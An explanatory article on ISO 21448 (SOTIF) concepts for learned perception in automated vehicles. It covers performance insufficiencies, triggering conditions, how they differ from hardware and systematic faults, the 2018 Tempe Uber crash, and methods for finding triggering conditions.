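# Performance Insufficiency and Triggering Conditions in Learned Perception

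## Hardware faults, software faults and failures without a fault

Safety engineers use the terms "performance insufficiency" and "triggering condition" to explain how a road vehicle can behave dangerously even though every part works as built. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a camera system's poor recognition of people in glare. A triggering condition is the circumstance on the road, here the glare, that turns this limit into dangerous behaviour. Both terms come from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). They matter most for learned perception, which is software trained on data to turn sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Older standards deal with parts that break and designs that contain mistakes, and the newer terms make sense only in the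 context of those standards.

### From sensor reading to braking

A camera behind the windscreen delivers perhaps thirty images a second, each a grid of brightness values. A neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable constants, turns each grid into candidate objects. Each candidate has a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", a position, a size and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold, and the rest form the object list. Further software tracks each object from one image to the next, often adds readings from radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and estimates the object's speed. In this arrangement, the planning software uses the object list rather than the image, and it commands the brakes if the car's predicted path crosses that of a listed object.

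Developers build a learned pedestrian detector from examples rather than from a programmer's description of a pedestrian. They collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of constants to reduce the "loss", a number that measures the network's errors on those images (missed objects, wrong classes and wrong positions). The detector's output is always approximate, because the loss rarely reaches zero and a loss of zero would not rule out errors on new images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that such a network could still err on images it processes after release. Statistical theory offers limits on these errors, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice, typically that images from the road come in the same mixture as those in the training set.

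Its errors take two forms. In a missed detection, a real object is absent from the list and the car does not react to it. In a false detection, the list contains an object that does not exist or that belongs to another class. The current text of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that takes a road sign on a highway for the vehicle ahead and brakes. Unnecessary braking can throw passengers off balance or cause the car behind to hit the braking car, which is why *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses unintended braking as its worked hazard. Lowering the threshold keeps more real pedestrians on the list but also lets in more false detections, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors takes a better network or better sensor data.

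### Risk and how engineers grade it

Engineers had a method for managing the risks of electronic systems long before cars used neural networks. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in parts from 1998, covers functional safety in all industries. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

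Risk here combines the probability and severity of harm. Harm means injury or damage to health. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that ISO 26262 excludes property damage, which the general ISO/IEC guide on safety terms includes. To grade the risk of a malfunction, engineers estimate its severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how well the people involved could react in time to avert the harm). A failed brake matters little in a parked car, so time spent parked adds nothing to the risk. A slight pull on the steering wheel may be alarming but still easy to correct.

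The three grades together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Level D applies where the malfunction could kill, the situation is common and the driver has little chance of preventing the injury. Each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one, so a potentially fatal and uncontrollable malfunction in a very rare situation can be rated A. The grades are estimates, and two companies can grade the same malfunction differently. The controllability grade also depends on someone paying attention. For self-driving vehicles, Putze and colleagues propose counting the driving system among those able to prevent the harm.

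The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions for which its maker specifies it, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only to the extent that the vehicle's actual surroundings resemble those its designers considered. The National Academies stress this dependence, which causes most of the trouble with learned perception.

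### Two kinds of fault

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 divide faults by origin. A random hardware fault is a physical defect that appears at an unpredictable time, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory cell that loses its charge. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) notes that no development process can eliminate these faults, because all electronics eventually fail. Engineers can still estimate their rate, because manufacturers have observed very large numbers of similar components as they age.

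*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) uses a warning lamp as its example. The lamp fails to indicate if a resistor breaks the circuit, a capacitor short-circuits, or two bulbs both burn out. Engineers estimate a failure rate for each component from historical data. They add the rates for the resistor and the capacitor, since either fault is enough to disable the lamp. For the bulbs, they multiply two small probabilities, which is valid only if the bulbs fail independently.

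Hardware failure rates are usually measured in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. ISO 26262 allows at most 10 FIT for hardware at ASIL D and at most 100 FIT at levels B and C. Over 9,500 operating hours, the magazine's estimate of a car's useful life, 10 FIT gives a failure probability of 10 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500, or about 0.000095, so roughly one car in 10,500 would suffer the failure at some point in its life. This result is only as accurate as the component data behind it, but an assessor can ask where each rate came from and redo the calculation.

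A systematic fault is a defect of design, code or process, and it produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Texas Instruments gives the example of a car whose specification calls for square wheels. Every car built has them even though no component has failed, so examining a tenth car would reveal nothing new. A more realistic example is a mistake in a chip's circuit design. Such a fault is present in every copy from the first day, but whether it causes a failure depends on what the copy encounters. Handbooks don't list a failure rate for it, and engineers who knew enough about the fault to calculate one would correct it instead.

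Both standards accordingly exclude systematic failures from the hardware figures and counter them with disciplined development. For the chip, an assessor asks for reviewed requirements, tests that trace back to them, and a record of the test results and how the designers dealt with them. The higher the ASIL, the more of this work the standard requires. This work gives confidence in the development process but does not produce a failure rate per hour. An ASIL D rating for software therefore describes how strictly its developers had to work, while the 10 FIT figure applies to the hardware it runs on.

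### A pedestrian against low sun

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an automated car is travelling west along a city street at 50 km/h late on a winter afternoon, with nobody on board watching the road. Its operational design domain covers dry city streets in daylight and does not exclude a low sun. The car relies on its front camera to recognise pedestrians. The sun is just above the far end of the street, and its light scatters in the windscreen and the lens, turning the middle of the image almost white. A woman steps onto a crossing forty metres ahead, but her outline is barely visible in the image. The network produces a candidate detection in the right place but gives it a "pedestrian" score of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software discards it and outputs an object list that includes the parked cars but omits the woman.

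The planning software treats the road as free and holds the car's speed, so the car gets about 14 metres closer to the woman each second. When a building shades the lens, the score rises, the woman appears on the list and the car brakes as hard as it can, but she is then only eight metres away. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car would need about twelve metres to stop, so it reaches her at about 29 km/h.

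Engineers then check the car for hardware and software faults, following the approach of ISO 26262. The camera passes its tests and the lens is clean. The memory holds exactly the constants that training produced, and the processor has carried out every multiplication correctly. The code discards candidates below 0.5, as its specification requires. When the engineers replay the recorded images on a second, new computer, it misses the woman too. They find no faulty component and no line of code that departs from its specification. The National Academies found that nobody can inspect the internals of networks this size and see where the training left gaps.

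*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a vehicle can be perfectly safe by the measure of ISO 26262 and still cause accidents. The 2011 edition of the standard explicitly excluded "nominal performance" from its scope, as shown in the marked-up comparison that ISO (2018) issued with the revised vocabulary. Nominal performance is how well a system does its job when it has no faults.

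There is a practical reason to treat the low-sun miss separately from systematic faults, although ISO concedes in the 2022 text that such weaknesses could be read as systematic faults. The miss does resemble one, since it sits in the design, affects every car with the same software, and recurs in the same light. But ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and looks for deviations from it, and in the low-sun case there was no deviation to find. A careful code review would have confirmed that the code was correct. A search for difficult light conditions, more training images taken against the sun, a second type of sensor, or an operational design domain that excludes such light might have helped. ISO 21448 calls the weakness a functional insufficiency, and ISO explicitly lists such insufficiencies in AI-based algorithms among the causes of danger that the standard covers.

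The probability of harm is also harder to estimate. For the warning lamp, an engineer could add up failure rates from component data. For the woman on the crossing, the probability depends on how often this car will meet a pedestrian in front of a low sun and how often the detector will then fail for long enough to matter. No component handbook contains either figure, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. But that is a rate per picture in a fixed collection, whereas 10 FIT is a rate per hour of operation. Nobody can convert one into the other without knowing what images the car will encounter on the road. The detector also tends to fail on successive images, since glare that spoils one usually spoils the next.

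### How ISO 21448 came about

Work on the problem began as a sub-group within the second revision of the older standard, ISO 26262, according to the trade publication Automotive IQ's *SOTIF*. Putze and colleagues date the start of ISO 21448 to 2016. In January 2019 ISO released a publicly available specification (ISO, 2019), a provisional document used when industry cannot wait for a full standard. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such a document lapses unless it becomes a standard within six years. A company could claim compliance with the 2019 text by listing the text's objectives and arguing that it had met them.

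The specification was intended for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 on the industry's automation scale, where a human still watches the road. It stated that higher levels might need additional measures. Its vocabulary differed slightly from today's, so papers from that period use "triggering event" for triggering condition and "performance limitation" for performance insufficiency.

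The full standard followed in June 2022. It covers all levels of driving automation, from level 1, where the system only helps to steer or to control speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without human help. ISO also reworked the definitions and added a clause on the period after release. The standard has some legal weight. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues report that a German ordinance on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

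ISO is preparing a second edition that will replace the 2022 text. The project began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. In June 2026 it was still at the stage where a committee registers new work, and its published scope matched the existing one, so the 2022 edition remains the one to work from.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, addresses the same weaknesses through a safety case, which the maker of an automated vehicle must write and an assessor must examine. It builds on the older standards, although *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found that the version at the time mapped only a few of its requirements to clauses of ISO 26262.

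## Deciding whether a perception failure is a fault or an insufficiency

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its engineers must identify the kind of failure before they can choose a remedy. If they find neither a random hardware fault nor a systematic fault, they consult ISO 21448.

### The definitions in ISO 21448

ISO uses "functional insufficiency" for two kinds of weakness: insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency. Either can exist in the vehicle as a whole or in one electronic element, such as a camera or the software that detects objects.

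An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. In one of ISO's examples, the specification of an adaptive cruise control is incomplete about following distance, and the car drives too close to the vehicle ahead. In another, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it properly.

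A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. ISO mentions limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation, which would include weak brakes.

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. It may consist of several circumstances that build up gradually. In the case of the woman on the crossing in low sun, the triggering condition was the sun's position combined with her position in the whitened part of the image.

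These definitions also cover misuse by the driver. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car then doesn't respond to a stop sign, that is direct misuse, which ISO treats as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while a hands-free assistant steers commits indirect misuse. Falling asleep doesn't cause a steering error, but it leaves the driver unable to correct one. If the car has a driver-monitoring camera system that fails to detect that the driver is asleep, that system has a functional insufficiency of its own.

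ISO calls a weakness a "potential" performance insufficiency until somebody has shown that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour. A detector with poor test results at dusk has a potential performance insufficiency. This becomes a performance insufficiency once engineers show that the missed detections could, for example, keep the car from braking. Calling something a performance insufficiency is therefore a claim about the whole vehicle as well as the detector.

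### From a road sign to an injury

In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Suppose the sign stands on the outside of a bend, so that it briefly appears straight ahead of the car. This view of the sign is the triggering condition. It activates the classifier's performance insufficiency, which is its limited accuracy, and the classifier labels the sign "car". The object list then contains a vehicle that does not exist. ISO calls this an output insufficiency, meaning what an element delivers when a triggering condition activates its weakness.

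The planning software responds to the list, and the car brakes hard although the road ahead is empty. This braking is the hazardous behaviour, a term that always refers to the vehicle as a whole. It creates a hazard, or potential source of harm, which here is sudden strong deceleration in fast traffic. If another car is following closely, the hazard and the situation together make a hazardous event. Harm follows if the driver behind cannot stop or steer away in time. The following car contributes to the injury but is not part of the triggering condition, because the braking would have happened without it.

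ISO calls a weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if the output insufficiency it produces is enough on its own to cause hazardous behaviour. A weakness that causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with others is a multiple-point functional insufficiency. For example, if the braking system requires the radar to confirm what the camera reports, a wrong label from the camera is harmless until the radar also errs, perhaps because the metal sign returns a strong echo.

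Putze and colleagues found a logical defect in the definitions behind this chain. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "hazardous behaviour", but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. Inferring a definition from ISO's diagrams would be circular. The diagrams show hazardous behaviour leading to a hazard and resulting from a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition has activated, but the definitions of all three terms depend on hazardous behaviour. The definition of SOTIF has the same problem because it relies on hazards and functional insufficiencies.

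Putze and colleagues repair the chain of definitions by starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines without using any of the disputed terms. They then take the definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide on safety terms. They define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard, and then define the remaining terms in order. They stress that behaviour includes omissions, such as failing to slow down.

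One example is a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The automated car behind it follows too closely because its sensors cannot observe the load well, which is a performance insufficiency. When the ice falls, the car makes an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified inadequately, which is an insufficiency of specification.

The repair removes the circularity but does not specify how hard or how long a car must brake before the braking counts as hazardous. ISO allows an acceptance criterion, the standard for judging whether a risk is reasonable, to include physical limits of this kind, but someone still has to choose the limits.

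### Questions to ask about a failure

The definitions suggest an order in which to investigate a wrong detection.

1. Did every physical part work? Engineers inspect the sensors, compare the stored constants with the released copy, and replay the recorded data on a second computer. If a part was defective, the failure involves a random hardware fault.
2. Did the code, the constants and the training process meet their written requirements? If they did not, there is a systematic fault.
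3. Did the requirements cover the situation, and would a car that met them have been safe? If not, there is an insufficiency of specification.
4. Did the sensor, the computer or the network reach a limit of what it can do? If so, there is a performance insufficiency, and the engineers must identify the condition that triggered it.
5. Can the error contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle? Until they can show this, the insufficiency remains a potential one.

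The investigation starts with hardware because ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, and because a damaged memory chip can make a good detector look weak. Finding one cause doesn't end the investigation, since a failure may have several.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) contrasts insufficiencies with typical faults such as memory bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. If a flip alters one of the network's constants, the detector may miss pedestrians even in perfect light. Comparing the network with its released copy exposes the change, and a second computer without the flip detects the pedestrian. If the flip struck a value that the processor overwrote a moment later, it leaves no trace, and engineers can only infer the flip from their failure to reproduce the error.

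A bug in preprocessing, the code that prepares each image for the network, is harder to recognise. Suppose the developers trained the network on images with colour values in the order red, green, blue, but the code in the car supplies blue first. The network may still detect most pedestrians, but with lower confidence scores, so the bug looks like mediocre performance. The error recurs on every computer that runs the code. If the interface specification states the colour order, the code violates it and the bug is a systematic fault. If nobody specified the order, the bug is an insufficiency of specification.

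*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in the safety functions of any industry, lists wrong training labels among the main causes of errors in learning. Suppose annotators skipped every pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car. If their instructions required them to label such pedestrians, they departed from a requirement and the fault is systematic. If the instructions didn't cover them, the specification was insufficient, because ISO counts requirements derived from the specification as part of it. If the instructions tolerated a small share of wrong labels and the network learned from that share, engineers would probably record a performance insufficiency.

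The absence of an object class from the training data can also be either a fault or an insufficiency. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If no requirement mentioned people on electric scooters, their absence is an insufficiency of specification, as with ISO's uncommon road sign. If a requirement did mention them but the data team never collected the images, the omission is a systematic fault.

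The pedestrian-in-glare case gets past the first three questions and is classified at the fourth as a performance insufficiency. But the answer to the third question is debatable. An assessor could object that the operational design domain should have excluded a low sun because the camera could not handle it, which would make the weakness one of specification too. Both descriptions can be correct, and each suggests a remedy (a better sensor or a narrower domain).

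Whether the preprocessing bug, the labels and the missing class count as faults or insufficiencies depends on what requirements the developers had written down. A company with sparse requirements will therefore find fewer faults and more insufficiencies than a company with detailed ones, even if their cars make identical errors.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and had street lighting, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat.

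The driving system received data from radar, lidar and a camera. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's explanation that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At about 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second), the car was roughly 100 metres away when it first detected her, and a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about 20 metres.

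The label changed several times, including between "vehicle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the system did not register that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary object. It then used lidar data to classify her as a moving bicycle on a collision course. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres away. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gently. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the collision.

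On the first question, there is no sign of a hardware fault, since the sensors produced data on Herzberg throughout. On the second, there is no clear departure from the design either, because Uber had chosen the gentle slowdown. Much of the crash falls under the third question. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had not programmed the car to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, and KPBS (2019) reported from the same investigation that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Assuming that the code followed its design, the rule that discarded an object's track when its label changed was also a weakness of specification.

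The unstable label belongs under the fourth question. On a lit, dry road, with three kinds of sensor and more than five seconds, the software could not consistently classify what it had detected. That is a performance insufficiency, but it is hard to separate from the weakness in the design, which made no provision for pedestrians away from crosswalks and so may have made it harder to recognise one. A tracker that kept an object's past positions when its label changed might have revealed the pedestrian's sideways movement seconds earlier.

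A later robotaxi crash followed a similar pattern. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a car that ran into the rear half of an articulated bus. The car's sensors detected the rear half, but its tracking software discarded it in favour of the front half.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on her phone, and less than five months earlier Uber had reduced the crew of each test car to one safety driver. In ISO's terms, her inattention resembles indirect misuse, and the lack of an effective check on it was a further insufficiency. ISO expects two insufficiencies in such cases, one behind the car's dangerous behaviour and one behind the failure to catch the driver's inattention.

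Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This supports the view that the sensors had supplied enough data, though the claim is Uber's own. Nobody at Uber could have used this classification at the time, because ISO published its first SOTIF document ten months after the crash, and the 2022 standard applies to series production vehicles.

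### Whether insufficiencies are really a third category

ISO separates insufficiencies from systematic faults because the two call for different measures. This practical reason leaves open whether they differ in kind.

Learned detectors have no detailed statement of design intent, which arguably makes their failures hard to classify. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function replaces a formal specification, so engineers cannot trace individual behaviours to individual statements. For example, "detect pedestrians" is a requirement, but no document lists the patterns of brightness that count as a pedestrian.

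A second argument is that errors occur even in a correct build. Koopman and Widen observe that some radar pulses produce no return, sensors have a limited range, objects hide one another, and every measurement contains noise. A company that releases a detector which found 99 per cent of pedestrians in its tests expects further misses, whereas no company would release a brake controller expecting one command in a hundred to be wrong.

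The opposing case rests on the definition of systematic failure in IEC 61508, which TR 5469 repeats. A systematic failure is deterministically linked to a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar. The miss in low sun fits this definition. The same image and constants give the same score of 0.2, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors, and only new training, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain would remove the error. TR 5469 also notes that AI models are often deterministic although their output seems probabilistic. The apparent randomness comes from the road, where sun and pedestrians combine unpredictably. A bug in a calendar program that appears only on 29 February also depends on circumstances, and engineers still call it a systematic fault.

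The two sides differ over what counts as the design intent. If it is the detector's purpose, every miss is a malfunction, because nobody intended the detector to miss a pedestrian. ISO avoids this reading by defining intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. Under that definition, a camera that loses contrast against the sun is working as intended. Wider usage doesn't settle the matter, because "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). The definition of failure it adopts includes an inability to perform within specified limits. A detector that meets a limit of 99 per cent has not failed by that definition when it misses someone.

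The remedies are a better basis for deciding whether a failure is a fault or an insufficiency. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas et al., 2023) explains that a pair of identical driving systems cannot reveal an insufficiency, because both produce the same wrong output. Only systems of different design can disagree. Identical copies also share programming bugs, so this test separates insufficiencies from random hardware faults but not from systematic faults.

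Faults and insufficiencies differ more clearly in how engineers find and remove them. A code review can expose swapped colour values because a requirement states the correct order, whereas engineers find the glare weakness only by searching for difficult conditions. They can check the corrected colour order against the same requirement. The effects of adding glare images to the training data are harder to check. TR 5469 cautions that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, and that engineers cannot test each effect separately.

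Insufficiencies are therefore best treated as systematic weaknesses that need additional methods. The label does not make their probability easier to calculate, since the probability of failure from either the calendar bug or the glare depends on how often the triggering circumstances arise.

### How the newer AI documents divide the errors

ISO/IEC TR 5469 extends the existing measures against systematic failures to suit AI, without creating a third category, and refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations. It also sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards can handle it. Class I technology meets existing standards. Class II technology doesn't, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods to close the gap. For Class III, no sufficient methods were known when the report was published. One detector can span several classes, since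 its arithmetic libraries can be Class I while its trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, keeps the division that car engineers already use. It treats malfunctions of an AI system under adapted clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies under extended guidance from ISO 21448. Its scope covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It also extends the idea of an insufficiency beyond perception. For example, it applies to an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover because the controller doesn't need situational awareness.

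An "AI system" in this document is any item or element that uses one or more AI models. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that this definition is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act. Engineers must therefore first decide which parts of a function remain under ISO 26262 alone. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) starts with this decision for a battery estimation function and places the AI models and the system around them under ISO/PAS 8800. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive of the relevant standards on machine learning but concludes that even together, these standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

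The division between standards can also hide a dangerous component. ISO 26262 has a rating below ASIL A called QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers often read QM as "not relevant to safety". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026), challenges that reading with the example of a motorway assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The perception software places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The assistant offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

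Under ISO 26262, they graded the scenario 2 for severity (on a scale of 0 to 3), 2 for exposure (1 to 4) and 2 for controllability (0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). These grades give a rating of QM (quality management), and they recorded the scenario as not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. In the SOTIF analysis, they used the same severity and controllability grades but no exposure grade. Because both grades were above zero, they had to assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures.

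The example shows that a component can pass the ISO 26262 screening and still need examination under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed rather than showed that the risk exceeded the acceptance criterion, so that they could demonstrate the next steps. They also recommend a full SOTIF assessment of every AI perception component, whatever its rating. This is reasonable for hands-off driving, where drivers may not know the conditions in which the feature is safe.

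### How often insufficiencies are the cause

The best available counts of faults and insufficiencies come from California, where companies that test automated cars report their disengagements, the moments when a test car leaves automated mode. Fu and colleagues, from the chipmaker NXP, Eindhoven University of Technology and the research organisation TNO, classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports and found insufficiencies five times as often as faults. Hanselaar and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, give the shares as 69 per cent for insufficiencies and 14 per cent for faults. The remaining 17 per cent include reports too vague to classify and cases in which the system correctly handed over control without any danger.

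Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, just over ten hours of driving by nine brands of system. They compared the street with the car's display, which shows the objects the software has registered. They found 71 scenarios with output insufficiencies and judged that 62 of them, or 87 per cent, could have led to a collision or another hazardous situation if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. The most common insufficiencies were errors in the system's model of its surroundings, such as missed or non-existent objects, and errors in planning the car's motion.

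The five-to-one ratio probably overstates the share of insufficiencies. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where a company clearly reported one, and they acknowledge that the reports are often ambiguous and vary in detail. When a video showed no warning or other visible sign of a fault, they took this as evidence that the system had no internal fault. The swapped colour values would have produced no warning, so an observer would have counted the missed pedestrians as insufficiencies.

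The direction of the finding is still credible, because only a very large number of hidden bugs would reverse it. But the figures are shares of the disengagements recorded in a single year of supervised testing, not rates per kilometre or per hour.

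## Finding the conditions that trigger perception failures

Before engineers release a car, they must look for conditions that would make its perception fail, including conditions that have never come up in their tests. ISO 21448 offers a scheme for classifying what they find and, in Clause 7, guidance on how to search.

### Four groups of scenarios

ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, or snapshots of the surroundings, linked by actions and events. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian crossing under an overcast sky is a known scenario that is not hazardous, provided the car handles it reliably. The woman crossing in low sun is an unknown hazardous scenario until engineers have analysed the miss, when it becomes a known hazardous one. The remaining group, unknown and not hazardous,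 contains scenarios that nobody thought of but the car would handle well, such as a man carrying a mattress on his head.

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe the aim as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Discovering an unknown scenario makes it known but does not make the car safer. Developers then make the scenario harmless with a better detector or keep the car out of it with a narrower operational design domain.

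Adee (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* that a scenario can be unknown in several ways. Nobody may have thought of the condition. The team may have listed it without knowing how the car would respond. Or two familiar conditions, such as dense traffic and partly hidden vehicles, may combine into a new one. The four groups are only a conceptual aid, since nobody can directly measure the size of the unknown ones. Estimating what a search has missed requires separate statistical methods.

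### What Clause 7 requires

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers how to identify and evaluate potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It divides the analysis into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. The team then estimates whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. If it isn't, they modify the function and repeat the analysis until it is, then plan the tests.

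ISO suggests methods for the search but does not require a particular one. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) selects ten from ISO's list as relevant to software that plans a car's path. The ten include analysing requirements, the operational design domain, boundary values, system architecture, algorithms and field experience. Conrad and Schildbach applied six of the ten and found that different methods sometimes led to the same condition.

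The standard also refers to three older techniques of safety analysis:

- Cause tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from one thing that could go wrong in a component and follows its effects forward.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats driving as a control problem. Analysts list commands that would be dangerous to give, omit or give at the wrong moment, and then look for circumstances that could lead to them.

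Adee finds the first two a poor fit for perception. A cause tree normally treats causes as independent, but rain, for example, changes both the light and the road surface. It also treats continuous quantities such as brightness as either present or absent. FMEA examines one failure at a time, so it overlooks misses that occur only when several conditions combine. Teams also tend to leave these analyses unchanged, even when later tests reveal new conditions.

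### Expert lists and guide words

A team usually starts with what its members already know. The most detailed public example is Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It covers a generic Level 3 highway system, which drives itself but needs a person ready to take over on request. The system relies on cameras and radar, supported by satellite positioning and maps.

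Becker and colleagues followed the 2019 specification, which did not yet formally cover Level 3. They identified four hazards: leaving the lane or road, changing into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system such as emergency braking. They then listed known limits of the sensors and algorithms and used STPA to look for further causes. This produced 59 potential triggering events from system limitations and 22 from the driver's interaction with the car, along with 126 possible countermeasures.

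Of the 59 events, 20 concern the camera, the radar or positioning and maps, 35 concern the software and four concern the system as a whole. One of the events is that the tracking software may register the cab of a truck but not its flatbed trailer. Koopman and Widen describe a similar error in a robotaxi's crash into an articulated bus. Analyzing a tracker methodically can therefore uncover realistic failures without test drives.

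For the driver, they used guide words, which are short prompts that make analysts consider one kind of deviation at a time. "Not understanding" suggests a driver who misreads a warning, and "unable" suggests one who is asleep or ill when the car hands back control. Guide words make a team less likely to skip an obvious possibility, but the analysts still have to think of the answers themselves.

The count of 59 does not measure danger. Becker and colleagues did no simulation or testing, so all these conditions would now be called potential triggering conditions. Some entries also describe an error rather than a circumstance on the road. For example, "The lane model algorithm may incorrectly determine the edges of features" would now count as an insufficiency, and a team would still have to find out what triggers it. The count also depends on the chosen level of detail. Becker and colleagues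 show that the single entry on low-contrast lane markings could be split into separate entries for unusual markings, short markings at roadworks, and a change from asphalt to concrete.

They supplemented expert knowledge with the categories in a US database of fatal crashes. One category, erratic driving, led them to a condition they might otherwise have missed. When lane markings disappear, the system may follow the vehicle ahead, and if that vehicle swerves, the system may swerve too. Crash records are useful for finding such behaviour by other road users, but less useful for finding weaknesses peculiar to machines, such as braking for a road sign mistaken for a car, because few human drivers make those errors.

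### Structured descriptions of the road

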